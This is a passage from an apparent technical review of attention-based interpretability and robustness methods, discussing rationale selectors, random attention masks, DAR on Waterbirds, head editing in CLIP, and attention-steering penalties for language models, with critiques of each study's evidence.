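A selector can choose words that people marked even when the predictor ignores what those words mean. Suppose the selector picks one suitable word in each positive review and two in each negative one. Its overlap with the human-marked passages could be high even if the predictor only counted the selected words. Replacing those words with neutral ones in the same positions would reveal this, because the predictions would stay the same.

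### Does random selection create shortcuts too?

One of Liu and colleagues' experiments seems to count against random masks. They trained a selector on beer-aroma reviews using only the penalties for length and scattering, so its training didn't reward choosing informative words. They then trained a predictor on the selected 10% of each review. It reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews, close to that of a predictor trained on full reviews. The full-text predictor scored only about 58% on the same selections.

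Liu and colleagues conclude that the selections contained little real sentiment and that the first predictor had learned meaningless patterns. The 58% figure probably understates how much sentiment the selections contained, because the full-text predictor had never trained on such short excerpts. But the first predictor generalised poorly to the validation reviews, so most of its 95% can't have come from real sentiment.

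The poor generalisation also suggests that the predictor had probably memorised its training reviews rather than using a code in the mask. If a selector tends to choose full stops in positive reviews and commas in negative ones, it should do the same in new reviews, and a predictor that has learned this code should stay accurate. Memorising would be feasible because there were about 30,000 training reviews, and 14 words are often enough to identify one of them.

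A predictor can memorise more easily if it receives the same words from a review every time. Liu and colleagues don't say whether the selections changed between passes through the data. Their selector makes random draws, but its training discourages randomness. In a 144-word review, choosing each word independently with a probability of 10% would produce about 26 switches between visible and hidden words. A single block of 14 words has at most two, so its penalty for scattering is much smaller. If training settled on such blocks, the predictor would have received nearly the same words from each review on every pass.

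Random attention pretraining can draw a new mask each time, without a trained selector. A predictor would then have to memorise many different excerpts from each review, which is much harder. This is still possible because a rare word, such as a brewery's name, can identify a review whenever it is visible.

The experiment shows how badly a predictor can overfit to uninformative excerpts, but it doesn't refute the argument for random masks, which concerns the average over all reviews and masks. Such overfitting matters for pretraining because attention can exploit errors in the frozen layers, including anything they have memorised. It would be sensible to draw new masks on every pass and to check the downstream layers on randomly masked reviews that they haven't trained on. Liu and colleagues didn't compare their attacker with a predictor trained on freshly drawn random masks, so it is unclear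 which remedy works better.

### Retraining attention on balanced images

Neither the attacker nor random masks are designed to remove a dataset correlation, such as the link between Lindqvist's name and positive reviews. Researchers usually test for reliance on such a correlation by measuring accuracy on examples that break it. Waterbirds, a common benchmark, requires a classifier to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds in the training images appear against water and most landbirds against land, so the useful test images are those where the bird and the background don't match.

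Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, start with a convolutional network trained in the ordinary way. Such a network usually averages its features over all positions in an image before classifying it, which mixes features of the object, such as a bird, with those of the background. Their method, DAR, freezes the convolutional layers and replaces the average with an attention layer. It then trains that layer and the final classification layer on 1,000 balanced images, in which the background doesn't predict the label. They compare DAR with an earlier method, DFR, which keeps the average and retrains only the final layer on the same kind of balanced data.

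The table shows accuracy on mismatched images from three datasets, averaged over all the mismatched groups, so accuracy in the worst group may be lower. In UrbanCars, both the background and a nearby object hint at the type of car. In Dominoes, each image combines a handwritten digit with a photograph of an object, and the object determines the label. The last column shows how much of the network's response in Dominoes depended on the object. To measure this, Chew and Wang replaced either the object or the digit with one from another image and compared how much the output changed.

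| Training | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | Dominoes | Effect due to the object in Dominoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.4% | 73.0% | 67.5% | 69.9% |
| DFR | 73.3% | 87.1% | 75.6% | 81.6% |
| DAR | 74.6% | 89.7% | 79.0% | 95.2% |

DAR's advantage over DFR on Waterbirds is small, and a method that uses background labels for the whole training set did better, at 76.7%. DAR also gave no clear advantage when the misleading feature was the colour of a handwritten digit. Attention can favour some positions over others, but the colour and the shape of a digit occupy the same position.

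The last column is stronger evidence than accuracy because it comes from changing the input. It shows that the network with DAR relies almost entirely on the object. A network trained on data without the misleading correlation scored nearly the same, at 95.6%. But the test replaces a whole half of the image at once, so it doesn't show whether the positions with the most attention within the photograph matter most, which is what a reader of a heatmap would want to know.

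Unlike random attention pretraining, DAR freezes the layers before attention and trains attention jointly with the classification layer, so a combinatorial shortcut remains possible. Balancing the images removes the link between background and label, but attention could still signal the class by favouring one kind of background patch for waterbirds and another for landbirds. The Dominoes results show no sign of this, since the digit had little effect on the output.

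### Correcting attention heads in CLIP

A model can also become more robust without any change to its attention weights. *Debiasing CLIP* (Yeo, Mao and colleagues, 2025) works with CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with short descriptions such as "a photo of a waterbird". CLIP's image encoder is a transformer whose final representation of an image is a sum that includes a separate contribution from each attention head.

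Their method freezes all of CLIP's weights. It finds the heads to correct using validation images labelled for both bird and background, comparing the mismatched images that CLIP classifies wrongly with those it classifies correctly. It treats heads that stand out in the wrongly classified images as spurious and those that stand out in the correctly classified ones as useful for recognising the bird. It then replaces each spurious head's output with its average over the dataset, and amplifies the parts of the useful heads' output that match differences between waterbirds and landbirds listed in words by the language model GPT-4o.

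The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, which is the accuracy on the bird and background combination where the model does worst. The rows are three sizes of CLIP, from smallest to largest.

| Model | Unchanged | Spurious heads averaged | Useful heads amplified | Both | Both, on random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 49.7% | 62.5% | 67.3% | 73.3% | 36.9% |
| ViT-L/14 | 44.5% | 51.8% | 72.9% | 74.6% | 15.2% |
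| ViT-H/14 | 50.3% | 60.5% | 69.7% | 71.3% | 43.1% |

Applying the same changes to random heads made every model worse, so the choice of heads matters. Amplifying the useful heads helped more than suppressing the spurious ones, especially in ViT-L/14, so much of the improvement comes from strengthening good evidence.

Yeo and colleagues also found that the spurious heads for Waterbirds seemed to link backgrounds with types of bird rather than just represent the backgrounds. Suppressing a different set of heads harmed CLIP's ability to recognise backgrounds much more than suppressing the spurious heads did.

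The method edits the heads' outputs just before the model adds them up, so every attention weight stays the same. Worst-group accuracy still rose by 21 to 30 points, so better accuracy on shifted data can't show by itself that the attention weights have become a better explanation.

### Steering language-model attention toward chosen words

Other researchers have tried to direct the attention of language models to the words that ought to determine the answer. Han, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *CAT*, had people write a few examples that show which earlier words each important word depends on. A language model then annotated the rest of the training data in the same way. During training, they averaged the attention weights over all layers and heads and added a penalty,

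max(0, α − C/N),

for each position in the text. C is the average attention from that position to the words marked as causes, and N is the average attention to all the other words.

They mostly set α between 0.05 and 0.35, so marked words could get less attention than the average for the rest without incurring a penalty. Attention sinks make this stricter than it sounds because they raise that average. If one sink takes 80% of the attention and 100 other tokens share the rest equally, each of those tokens gets about a fifth of the average for all the others, including the sink. Setting α to 0.3 would then require a marked token to get about 50% more attention than an ordinary one.

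In a task created to test this method, a model predicts a person's cancer risk from eight attributes. The true answer depends only on smoking, weight and exercise. Yellow fingers, clothing size and hormones vary with these three in the training data, but independently of them in the shifted test data. With 800 training examples, the penalty raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on the shifted data from 64.5% to 90.5%.

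The 26-point gain comes from the most favourable comparison for this model. With 400 examples, accuracy rose only from 86.3% to 89.0%, and with 1,600 from 88.3% to 89.3%. The 26-point gain therefore mostly reflects one poor result for ordinary training, and Han and colleagues used only one random seed. On a harder version of the task, with more variables and a numerical answer, accuracy on shifted data rose from 25.4% to 55.9% when Han and colleagues trained all the weights of Qwen2.5 1.5B, but only from 38.7% to 46.1% when they trained a small set of added weights. Averaged over all models and versions, the gain on shifted data was 7.6 points.

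In Han and colleagues' plots of attention across the different kinds of attributes, the share for the true causes grows as α increases. But the penalty directly trains the average being plotted, so the plots show that the training worked, not that attention has become a better guide to what the model uses. The method also assumes that giving a word more attention increases its influence. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* identifies a similar assumption in methods that save memory by keeping only the tokens with the most accumulated attention. Han and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty and the model that wrote the annotations, but they don't report a useful control, which would be to apply the same penalty to randomly chosen words.

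In *Learning to Focus*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) use a large "teacher" model to find tokens that distract a smaller "student" model. They measure how sensitive each model is to each token in problems that the teacher solves and the student gets wrong. A token counts as a distraction if the student is much more sensitive to it than the teacher is, and if both models answer correctly once it is removed. They then train the student to match the teacher's answers to the original problems and to versions without the distractions.

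Guo and colleagues' "causal attention distillation" uses gradients to find distracting tokens and then trains the student on the teacher's outputs, without comparing attention weights. Removing distractions from both the problem and the student's partial answers raised Llama 3.2 3B's average accuracy on three mathematics tests from 50.3% with ordinary distillation to 53.2%. Removing the same number of random tokens lowered accuracy on two of the three tests, so the choice of tokens mattered. Guo and colleagues show an attention heatmap for only one problem, which can't establish a general change in attention.

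*SWEET* (2026) changes a model's weights to make it rely less on irrelevant information. The study inserted an irrelevant clause into mathematics problems and looked for an internal signal that a model was using the clause in its reasoning. In five models, the positions with the strongest signal gave the clause 1.6 to 3.5 times as much attention as comparable positions in the same solution. Attention to the rest of the problem was about the same at both kinds of position. The correlation between attention and the signal can't show that the extra attention caused the models to use the clause.

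*UNMASK* tests more directly what a classifier relies on by removing a suspicious feature from each text and measuring how much the probability of the associated label falls. It counts a feature as exploited only if the average fall is large enough and statistically significant. Running a similar test on the cancer task before and after attention training would show whether the model had stopped using clothing size. Comparing the size of each change in probability with the attention on the altered word would then test whether the weights had become more faithful.
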